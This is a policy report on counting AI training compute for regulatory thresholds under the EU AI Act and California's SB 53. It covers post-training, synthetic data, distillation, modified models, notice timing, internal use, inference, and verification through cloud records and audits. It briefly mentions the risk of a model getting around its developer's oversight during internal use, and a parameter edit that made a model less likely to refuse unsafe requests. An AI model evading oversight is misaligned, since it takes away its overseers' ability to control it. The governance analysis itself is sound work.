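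At those rates, reasoning training that started at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up with it in about four to seven months. Epoch AI concluded that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Growth that fast can't last long once the two are equal, because another tenfold rise in reasoning training would then make the whole run more than five times as large. So the estimate supports expecting reasoning training to take a large share of the total, but it is a poor guide to how large that share will eventually become.

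Chen and colleagues give figures from 2026 for Thomson Reuters, which modified a Qwen model made by another developer. In their calculation, reinforcement learning, including the judge models, took 44 per cent of Thomson's training compute. If the architecture method is accurate for the earlier stage of continued pre-training, the share is nearly 90 per cent. Both shares leave out the compute Qwen's developer used to train the original model. If the developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the largest amount in the Commission's annex, pre-training would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Thomson's reinforcement learning would be between 5 and 6 per cent of that. Its two stages of preference training, which are closer to what Heim and Koessler meant by fine-tuning, would be less than 0.2 per cent.

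Heim and Koessler may still be right about fine-tuning in the narrow sense, but 1 per cent can no longer be assumed for post-training as a whole. If post-training adds 1 per cent, including it changes the classification only of models whose pre-training compute is within 1 per cent of the threshold. If it adds a fifth, as with R1-Zero, every model with more than 8.3 × 10^24 operations of pre-training crosses the EU threshold. If post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, every model with more than 5.0 × 10^24 operations of pre-training does.

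Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also requires computation to write the answers that will be scored. The developer may train on only some of those answers. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model writes four answers of equal length and the developer trains it on one, the writing takes eight operations per parameter for every six used in training. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than half of the computation.

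The Commission has two definitions of training compute, and the compute a model uses to write answers during training might count under only one of them. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, developers count all compute that contributed to its capabilities. For other general-purpose models, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and the annex doesn't specify whether writing answers qualifies. Chen and colleagues counted all the work their chips did during reinforcement learning, including the judges' scoring, which made up about 6 per cent of their total.

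Heim and Koessler's point about scaling laws still holds. Epoch AI agrees that researchers don't understand well how much each kind of training adds to a model's capabilities, or how the kinds affect one another. But a rule that leaves out post-training gives post-training operations zero weight, and the available evidence suggests they may deserve more weight than pre-training operations.

Epoch AI's main example is o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. It scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain,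 however, came from letting o1 work longer on each answer, which isn't training. R1-Zero offers a cleaner comparison because the same model was tested throughout its training. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

These results show that two models trained with the same total computation can differ greatly in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The results come mostly from mathematics and science questions with definite answers, so they don't show that an operation of reinforcement learning adds more than one of pre-training to every ability a regulator might worry about. Epoch AI also notes that reasoning training depends on a strong pre-trained model.

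Heim and Koessler accept part of this. They cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Even a fivefold gain would make the invented model as capable as one pre-trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations, although counting its post-training raises its total only to 1.02 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler would allow for such gains when choosing the threshold and when testing the model, instead of changing what developers count. A lower threshold would work if post-training added about as much to every model, but it works less well when one developer uses 1 per cent of its compute for post-training and another uses 20 per cent.

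Regulators can count post-training compute without requiring a new report for every version of a model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when several variants of the same model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months, although the developer may use its own judgement of which variant is "best". The Commission treats all the versions that one developer makes from the same pre-training run as a single model.

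The Commission's annex doesn't settle whether to add together the post-training of different variants of a model. Suppose the invented developer had split its post-training equally between two variants, one for programming and one for medicine. Each variant would have a total of 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold, but the shared pre-training and both variants' post-training together come to 1.02 × 10^25, above it. The general rule suggests counting the variants separately, since the medical training contributed nothing to the programming variant, but the Commission also insists that the two are one model.

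### Synthetic data, teachers and reward models

Developers increasingly use models to produce training material for other models. Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took about 25 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. At that rate, the hypothetical developer would have used 2.25 × 10^24 operations for synthetic data instead of 0.8 × 10^24.

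The Commission counts the operations a model performs to generate data, including data the developer later rejects. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed them all to find the best. But the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because people may be unable to distinguish them from other public data. Read literally, the exemption would let the hypothetical developer publish its own synthetic data and subtract 0.8 × 10^24 operations from the total. This wouldn't bring its model below the threshold, but the same subtraction could be enough for a model slightly closer to the threshold.

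Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar problem with free resources. They would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets from others, but would consider counting any that the developer itself released in, say, the six months before the project began. The Commission could apply the same limit to synthetic data.

A developer that buys its synthetic data from another company's model may have no way of knowing how many operations it took to produce. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on what is known about the service and the market price of compute. The estimate would be rough, but leaving those operations out of the total would reward developers for outsourcing data generation.

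Models now do more than generate training data. They also filter and grade text, and break solutions to mathematics problems into steps. Developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The Commission's general rule seems to cover all of this, but its specific instructions cover only data generation. Epoch AI's published estimates leave out synthetic data, so they are not directly comparable with a developer's EU figure.

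Distillation makes training compute an even less reliable guide to capability. The student model learns from the teacher model's detailed predictions, and can end up far more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. The total could include the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher to produce its predictions, and to train the teacher. The Commission expressly leaves out the last, which is usually by far the largest.

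A developer could therefore train a teacher with 2 × 10^25 operations, distil it into a student with 3 × 10^24, and sell only the student. The student would be well below the EU threshold, even if it could do most of what the teacher could. EU law might still cover the teacher, but only if the developer had also placed it on the market. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training as part of the project. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of R1, the model used as V3's teacher.

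Counting the teacher's compute towards the student's total would overstate the capability of weak students. One large teacher can train many students, including models small enough for a phone. If the teacher's full compute counted towards each one, a student that learned little from the teacher would be subject to the same requirements as the teacher. Neither including nor excluding the teacher's compute gives a good estimate of the student's capability, which depends on how much the student learned. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to name the teacher and report its compute separately, and then decide whether the student needs testing.

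Reward models usually matter less, and not every developer needs one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards factually correct answers, for example in mathematics or programming, where a program can often score the answers. For less clear-cut tasks, the quality of the reward model largely determines what the main model learns, and Epoch AI notes that developers may generate millions of answers to train one. The Commission exempts the compute used to train a reward model but has no exemption for the compute used to run it. A developer that follows the general rule should therefore count the compute used for scoring, as Chen and colleagues did.

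### Discarded runs and experiments

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The Commission's narrower exception covers compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to a more efficient training method. It also covers evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and failed experiments in generating synthetic data.

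Casper and colleagues reply that developers train, test and retrain until they are satisfied, and that some train several versions and keep the best. Training the rejected versions is part of how the developer finds the one it keeps. The Commission reasons the same way about the 100 samples, and it is hard to see why this reasoning should apply to rejected text but not to rejected models.

A stronger argument for leaving experiments out is that the computation spent on them reveals little about the model a regulator has to judge. If two developers end up with identical models, one at the first attempt and the other at the fifth, the models are equally dangerous, but a full project count makes the second look much larger. Experiments also inform more than one model. If the invented developer used its 5.0 × 10^24 operations of experiments for three models, it could count the full amount towards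 each model or a third towards each. Counting a third would reduce this model's total from 1.6 × 10^25 to about 1.27 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues admit that some ambiguity of this kind is inevitable.

Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned that developers will game the rules. If a rule exempts a category of work, developers near a threshold have a reason to move work into that category, or at least to relabel work as belonging to it. That is a good argument against generous exceptions, but their own proposal includes one. To avoid discouraging safety work, they would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Under a rule that counts pre-training and post-training, the invented developer would need to class only a sixth of its post-training as safety work to bring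 its total from 1.02 × 10^25 down to 10^25. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that auditors can check, and they acknowledge that the line between safety and capability is often unclear.

The Commission's phrase "lessons learnt by humans" is also becoming harder to apply, because algorithms sometimes learn the lessons instead. For one stage of training, Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to choose the mixture of training data. It trained a smaller model on various mixtures, used the scores to predict which others would do well, and then repeated the process with the full-sized model. The combined score it was trying to improve rose from 0.20 with the mixture people had chosen to 0.70 with the final one. The developers discarded the trial models, but the algorithm had used their results to produce a better model. On a strict reading, the exception therefore wouldn't apply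 if the developer had to calculate cumulative compute. Chen and colleagues' breakdown doesn't list these trials separately.

Requiring developers to report each activity separately, as Casper and colleagues propose, would let a regulator calculate the total under any counting rule and see whether a model's classification depended on a disputed item. Chen and colleagues' breakdown by stage shows that such reporting is feasible, at least for a modest project. In the EU, a developer that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method, but it need not report each activity separately. Rounded to two figures, a total of 1.02 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which appears to be exactly at the threshold when the actual total is slightly over.

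My own ordering of the items would follow how directly they shape the finished model.

Post-training and the generation of private synthetic data have the strongest case for being counted, because they change the model's parameters or supply what it learns from, and the developer has records of both. Learning from a teacher model does make a model more capable, but adding the teacher's training compute to the total may greatly overstate the gain. Discarded experiments have the weakest case, because the compute spent on them reflects the developer's budget more than the model.

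### Building on someone else's model

Many companies start with a model that another developer has trained. If they become responsible for a general-purpose model and have to calculate its cumulative compute, the Commission requires them to include the compute used to produce the weights they started from. Casper and colleagues would leave that compute out if the original model was free and open, because its history is often impossible to trace and its capabilities are already available to everyone. If the original model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as assumed, Thomson's total would be about 4.1 × 10^24 under the Commission's rule. Casper and colleagues would start from Thomson Reuters' own 4.6 × 10^23 and add the compute for its data work and trials. Their rule gives the largest total for the invented model, but it could give a much smaller total than the Commission's here.

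The AI Act also leaves it unclear who is responsible for a modified model. It places duties on the "provider", broadly the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. Under one recital, developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when a modified model counts as a new one. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of a model, which leaves it ambiguous whether the law covers some modified models.

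According to the Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

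A company that exceeds this threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model must document only its changes and the new training data, not the whole model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to as well, and the company must notify the European Commission and take on the full duties for such models. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. In its guidelines, the Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, but it expects the number to grow. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

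Companies often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't reasonably be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. The substitute figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

This fallback can reverse the result. If Qwen's original training took 3.7 × 10^24 operations, Thomson Reuters would have to use more than 1.2 × 10^24 to become the provider, and it used only 4.6 × 10^23. If Thomson Reuters couldn't estimate the original figure, and the original model didn't pose systemic risk, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22, and the company used about 14 times that. Its responsibilities would then depend on how much Qwen's developer had chosen to publish.

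The one-third rule can also leave neither company responsible for a combined total above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. For example, if one company trains a model with 8.0 × 10^24 operations and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company doesn't become the provider under the compute test, and the first company isn't responsible for work that others did independently. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about it.

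Casper and colleagues note that California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, had a secondary threshold for further work on a model the bill already covered, since modest amounts of extra training can substantially change what a highly capable model does.

Some changes to a model need almost no training. Before the stages in their compute table, Chen and colleagues altered the model's expressed values partly by editing its parameters directly. They compared its internal activity on prompts that did and didn't produce the behaviour they wanted to remove, and used the difference to weaken that behaviour. Simpler versions of the technique, tested for comparison, also changed the model's values but made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests. An edit like that could matter a great deal to a regulator, yet it would use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat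 the edit as a significant change in systemic risk, but it would need evidence about the model's behaviour.

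## How early can the number be known?

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it before release. A law that classifies a model once, at release, also assumes that the total is final by then. Developers can estimate pre-training compute well in advance, but their estimates for later stages are much less reliable. Just before release, a developer with good records can calculate the total so far, but it may still grow because developers sometimes keep training models that people are already using.

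### Why developers plan large runs closely

Large runs are expensive enough that developers have to budget for the compute in advance. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues give a typical timetable in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. Developers plan their hardware 3 to 12 months before training, design the model 1 to 3 months before, and run scaling experiments 2 to 6 weeks before.

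In a scaling experiment, the developer trains a series of much smaller models and measures how the error falls as parameters and data increase. It then extends the curve to the size it can afford and chooses the number of parameters (P) and tokens (D) for the main run. The pre-training compute can then be calculated as 6 × P × D before the run starts. This estimate is more reliable than an ordinary forecast because the developer has largely decided the figure itself.

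The reserved hardware also limits how much compute a training run can use. Suppose the developer of the invented model booked its 16,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, so the developer would know months ahead that the model could cross the EU threshold of 10^25. The scaling experiments would then lower the estimate for pre-training to 9.0 × 10^24.

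Erben and colleagues had little public information about how companies work and relied partly on informal conversations with employees, so their dates are approximate. They also give several different dates for when a developer can be confident that it will cross a threshold. Their timetable puts the final commitment of resources between a few days and two weeks before training. Elsewhere they say that developers are sufficiently certain one to three weeks before training, and that they make the final decision on allocating compute three to four weeks before. These differences matter for duties that must begin before training, such as securing the data centre. They matter less for testing the finished model, because a large training run typically lasts two to six months.

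Giving a government their training plans would take developers little extra work. Belfield (2025) argues in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that companies already know a training run's expected start and end dates, its expected compute and the location of the cluster. With that information, outside testers could reserve staff and government security agencies could help protect the run. Companies might reasonably object to publishing it, since competitors could work out their costs and release dates, but they could give it to a government in confidence.

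### What makes a plan wrong

A developer may stop a training run early. If it plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations but progress stalls and it stops at 8.0 × 10^24, the model falls below the EU threshold even though the plan exceeded it. Belfield notes that scaling laws are not an exact science and that developers still get surprises during training. An early stop mostly produces a false alarm, and the regulator loses some preparation time.

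Extending a run is more serious, because a model that looked exempt can become covered. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released its Olmo 3 models on 20 November 2025. According to its paper *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 then resumed reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days, using 224 chips, and announced the result as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December.

That extension took about 112,900 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) records 96,561 GPU-hours for the original model's preference training and reinforcement learning, so Ai2 used more chip time on this kind of training after release than before it. The extension added about 9 per cent to the GPU-hours for the whole model. The number of operations probably rose by a smaller percentage, because chips tend to be less busy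 during reinforcement learning.

Even at full speed, the chips that trained Olmo 3.1 could have performed only about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold of 10^25. But a model that started above about 9.2 × 10^24 would cross the threshold if its developer increased its operations by 9 per cent after release.

The compute needed for reinforcement learning is hard to predict even before release. Morrison and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter models that Ai2 built from the same base. Further training took 0.6 per cent as many GPU-hours as the base model for the ordinary instruction-following version, and 8.6 per cent for the reasoning version. A developer that knew the base model's compute exactly but hadn't decided which version to make could still misjudge the total by several per cent.

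Much of the difference came from generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models and could reach 32,768. The developer can cap the length of an answer, but the average depends on what the model learns to do. If the average rises from 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, the same number of answers takes about 50 per cent more computation. The developer may also continue training for as long as scores keep improving. More than 90 per cent of Ai2's GPU-hours for reinforcement learning went on trials and failed runs, which suggests that the developers were still working out their training method.

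A small overrun of this kind can push the invented model over the EU threshold. Suppose its developer plans 9.0 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 0.8 × 10^24 for private synthetic data and, following the old rule of thumb of about 1 per cent, 0.1 × 10^24 for post-training. The planned total is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Reinforcement learning goes well, so the developer extends it until post-training reaches 1.2 × 10^24, and the total becomes 1.10 × 10^25. Because this is only 11 per cent above the plan, the developer's estimate meets the European Commission's 30 per cent standard for accuracy, even though it wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

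### One model from first plan to later update

The table shows the invented model at each of these stages. It uses the Commission's counting rule and, for the period before training, Erben and colleagues' timetable. The last row assumes an update that adds 9 per cent to the total. The right-hand column lists what a regulator could usefully require at each stage, whether or not current law requires it.

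| Stage | What the developer knows about the total | What a regulator could still require |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware planning, 3–12 months before training | A ceiling of about 1.6 × 10^25 | Early warning; time to recruit testers |
| Scaling experiments, 2–6 weeks before | Pre-training will take about 9.0 × 10^24; post-training is a guess | A draft estimate and a safety plan |
| Commitment of resources, days to 2 weeks before | A planned total of 9.9 × 10^24 | Formal notice; security in place before the run |
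| Pre-training | A running count, ending at 9.8 × 10^24 with synthetic data | Updated estimates; tests of partly trained versions |
| Post-training | The total passes 10^25 one-sixth of the way through and ends at 1.10 × 10^25 | Notice of the change of plan; tests before internal use |
| Use inside the company | 1.10 × 10^25, from records | Limits on internal access; incident reports |
| Release | 1.10 × 10^25 so far | Published test results; a delay if the results are bad |
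| Later update | 1.20 × 10^25 | New tests; changes to hosted versions |

If the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. A regulator can still require tests of the next version, but that requirement comes too late for the version already in circulation.

### How laws handle the timing

Of the laws now in force that this report covers, the EU's AI Act requires notice earliest. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text, requires notice "without delay" and no later than two weeks after a model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps this deadline.

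The European Commission's guidelines call for developers to estimate cumulative training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission. If it is below, they must keep monitoring actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. A developer may also have to notify during training if it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". This is a looser standard than knowing, and the Commission doesn't specify a probability. Erben and colleagues had asked for a clear definition of reasonable certainty.

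The invented model's developer wouldn't have to notify under its original plan, provided that it honestly expected to stay within 9.9 × 10^24. Its two weeks to notify would start when it decided to extend reinforcement learning, even if the running count was still below the threshold. If it never made a clear decision and let the run continue, the start date would be harder to establish.

Two weeks is short compared with a run of two to six months, but the invented model's pre-training lasts only a little over 16 days. If its developer had planned to cross the threshold and sent its notice two weeks after pre-training began, the Commission would hear about the run roughly two days before pre-training ended. The requirement to notify "without delay" should prevent that, but it is less precise than a fixed date before training.

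The European Commission applies the systemic-risk duties from the moment a model meets the legal condition, so an early notice doesn't bring them all forward. If compute is the only evidence, a model planned at 5 × 10^25 operations would reach that point a fifth of the way through its run. An early notice therefore has fairly minor consequences for a developer that stops training before then. A developer that fails to give a required notice can be fined, and the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

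California's SB 53 covers a developer early but requires much less at that stage. The text in AGORA includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a model meant to cross the threshold, so a developer can come under the law on the first day of a run. But it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has started. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must have a published safety framework. Its report on the model itself is due only by the time it deploys the model.

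The wording also leaves it somewhat unclear whether a half-finished model is covered. SB 53 defines a frontier *model* as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, while its definition of a frontier *developer* includes those who only intend to use that much. Read literally, the law could cover a developer months before it covers the model. Intent is harder to prove than a count of operations, although budgets, chip reservations and training plans would be good evidence of it.

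Biden's executive order came closer to the EU approach, because it required companies to report planned as well as ongoing development of models above its threshold. SB 53 doesn't replace that duty. The order also left it unclear when a model crossed the threshold, because, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out, it didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer whose model passed 10^26 only during fine-tuning couldn't have been sure that it had crossed the threshold.

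Both current laws are awkward to apply to updates after release. The European Commission applies its single-model rule to training both before and after release, but the AI Act's explanatory text mentions only work done "prior to deployment". These are consistent if each update counts as work done before the updated version is deployed, though the Act doesn't say this explicitly. SB 53 counts later training without a cut-off date and requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version. Large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

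Some developers may eventually update a model continuously rather than in separate training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. The regulator would have to choose the period, because almost any continuous programme will cross a fixed threshold if it lasts long enough.

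### Use inside the company

A duty that applies before deployment can still come too late if the developer's own staff use the model first. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. Employees could therefore use an unreleased model for months to write software or run experiments without this counting as deployment. During that time a thief could copy the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could cause damage through the company's own systems.

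SB 53 deals with part of this problem. A large developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and its framework must cover the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. On the three-month schedule, a developer could start using a model just after sending one summary and release it before the next was due. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to send these summaries.

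In the EU, the duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs part of a company's public service would probably qualify, but one used only to help researchers design its successor might not, especially since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

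The European Commission expected early notice from companies training a model "with a view to placing the model on the market" after the rules took effect. A company that plans to release its model is therefore covered before training, while one that trains an equally capable model purely for internal research may not be. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research with a broader interpretation, in which the Act applies to internally used AI *systems* with only narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical duties for such use are still undeveloped.

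Training compute is known before anyone uses the finished model, so the difficulty lies in the date the law chooses. Legislators worried about internal use could keep the same metric and apply duties when a developer starts pre-training or first uses a model above the threshold internally. But a notice sent before training would contain a plan and no test results.

### Computation after training

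No developer can know before release how much computation people will use to run its model. This matters more because extra inference compute can produce better answers as well as more text. A model can use it to reason for longer, try several approaches, or write many answers and keep the best.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

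1 − (1 − 0.05)^N

With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 per cent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, and many problems have no automatic check, so the gain is usually smaller. Still, the user in this example gets a much more capable tool without any change to the model.

Even 50 attempts at a question take very little computation. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the invented model, with its 100 billion parameters, needs about 2 × 10^15 operations for one attempt and 10^17 for 50, which is a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold. Making 50 attempts at each of 110 million questions would equal the model's training compute of 1.10 × 10^25 operations. Adding up all users' inference compute would therefore mainly measure a model's popularity, and would miss a single user who used a lot of compute on one dangerous problem.

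In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging, non-statutory code of practice, and found that none of these threshold regimes attached any duty to inference. SB 53, which Ansari didn't compare, has a threshold that doesn't count inference either. Developers of models above the EU threshold must still assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, which should include the ways people run it. The gap concerns models below the threshold that become more capable when users use more compute for each answer.

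Ansari suggests that repeated sampling or longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10^24 operations match one that would otherwise need 10^26. Such a model would fall well below both the European and American thresholds. This possibility illustrates why the gap could matter, but Ansari gives no measured example to show how large it is.

Erben and colleagues would leave ordinary inference out of the threshold, because users and other companies, rather than the developer, usually adopt these techniques. They would count inference used in training, such as writing practice answers for reinforcement learning. This division seems right for a test that has to work before release. A developer could report the longest reasoning time it plans to offer, but a user could still ask the same question 50 times, and anyone with a downloaded copy could set their own limit.

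Regulators could instead monitor how people use a model after release, for example through the cloud companies that run it. Of the 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference that Ansari examined, 15 already rely on technology in commercial use. But their readiness mostly depends on a cooperative company running the model. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware can avoid controls that work through a cloud provider.

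## Can anyone other than the developer check the number?

A developer with good records can calculate its model's training compute before release. Like Heim and Koessler, Erben and colleagues list "externally verifiable" among the advantages of training compute, but they claim only that cloud companies can "potentially" confirm how much a customer used. Such a check is useful only if someone carries it out, and in December 2026 the EU and California both still rely on figures that developers report themselves.

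The argument for outside checks depends on how large the training runs are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a developer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. The hardware formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 for those figures, so about 38,000 chips would be enough, but few organisations control even that many. Developers often rent their chips from cloud companies, whose billing records already include the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours used. A cloud company can therefore calculate, without seeing the model or its training data, how much computation a customer could have performed.

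A record of chip-hours doesn't show what the chips computed. The same bill could cover one huge training run, several small ones, or a finished model answering users' questions. Developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, have no outside company keeping records.

Checking a declared total is also different from finding a run that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, surveyed ways to enforce international AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips is likely to be the first method to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. A national regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector because a company that sells a model has to show it to the public, so the regulator knows whom to ask. The regulator doesn't have this advantage with models that a company keeps for internal use.

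The table lists the main kinds of evidence. The readiness ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms. "Ready" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that the mechanism still needs engineering work but no new scientific research. "Needs research" means that the idea is plausible but nobody has built a working prototype.

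| Evidence | What it can establish | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's declaration | What the developer says it used | Ready |
| Logs and site inspections | Whether the declared total fits the developer's records and equipment | Inspections ready; proof that a logged run took place needs research |
| Cloud records | The most that a customer could have used with one cloud company | Ready |
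| Public information | A rough range for a known model; the existence of a large data centre | Not rated |
| Power and other physical signals | Roughly how much computation a known facility performed | Ready for coarse detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research |

### Declarations and audited logs

A declaration costs very little, and the risk of a fine gives developers a reason to be honest. But an honest declaration can still be wrong, and the twelvefold discrepancy in the *Thomson* calculation suggests how large the mistakes can be.

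Comparing the architecture method with the hardware method, one of the checks Erben and colleagues propose, is enough to reveal a discrepancy like that. The comparison doesn't establish which figure is wrong, but it gives a regulator something specific to ask about. However, both sets of figures come from the developer, who could carefully falsify them so that they agree.

An auditor with access to the developer's logs can check the number better than an outsider can. Under one family of proposals, called proof of training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. The auditor picks an interval, repeats that part of the training, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. The copies should form an unbroken chain from the untrained model to the finished one, so leaving out a stretch of training would create a gap that the auditor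 might find.

Repeating 1 per cent of the invented model's pre-training would take 9.0 × 10^22 operations, or about four hours on the original 16,000 chips. That is a modest amount of computing, but the auditor would need the model and its data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. One suggestion is to run the test on a separate cluster that both sides trust. The chain also wouldn't cover computation outside the training run, such as the 0.8 × 10^24 operations that the invented developer used to generate synthetic data.

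Ansari considers proof of training still at the research stage. Ordinary site inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff time and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves a cluster to create a more continuous record. This would give auditors raw evidence for checking declared work, but it would not reveal undeclared chips, which the paper leaves outside its scope.

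### Cloud records

A cloud company's records set an upper limit on how much computation a developer did on rented chips. If the invented developer rented its chips for the 30 days it booked, they could have performed 4.1 × 10^25 operations at full speed, more than four times what pre-training took. The bill would show that the developer could have crossed the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, but not that it did.

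A small bill is more conclusive than a large one because it can rule out a run above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations on the rented chips. A customer that rented 3,000 H100s for the same 30 days could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations on them at full speed. However, the customer might also have used chips elsewhere.

Cloud companies can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips were and how much data passed between them. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often collect such data already, to keep their services running well. Software can also use the data to guess what kind of work a customer is doing. In one line of research, such software classified AI workloads from ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy.

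Software that identifies training runs with 95 per cent accuracy isn't reliable enough to act on without further checks. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are training runs above a threshold. The software would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves on a few types of machine, so accuracy could well be lower with real customers. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers trying to disguise their work.

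The cloud company may also not be very independent of the developer. OpenAI has had a close partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's internal use of its own data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by owning the hardware. This would close a legal gap, but the company would then be keeping the records on itself.

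Biden's executive order came closest to using cloud records. It directed the government to require cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models, and it required owners of very fast computing clusters to report the clusters' locations. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. At 34 per cent utilisation, a cluster half that size could have reached the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, and nobody would have had to report the cluster. Ansari thinks the order showed that cloud reporting is workable, but the reporting's accuracy was still untested against dishonest customers when President Donald Trump revoked the order.

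### Estimates from public information

Many developers publish too little for outsiders to use the architecture method. Erben and colleagues found that, of the companies then releasing reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Without such details, outsiders have to rely on the hardware formula and whatever they can learn about the chips from building permits, company statements and satellite images.

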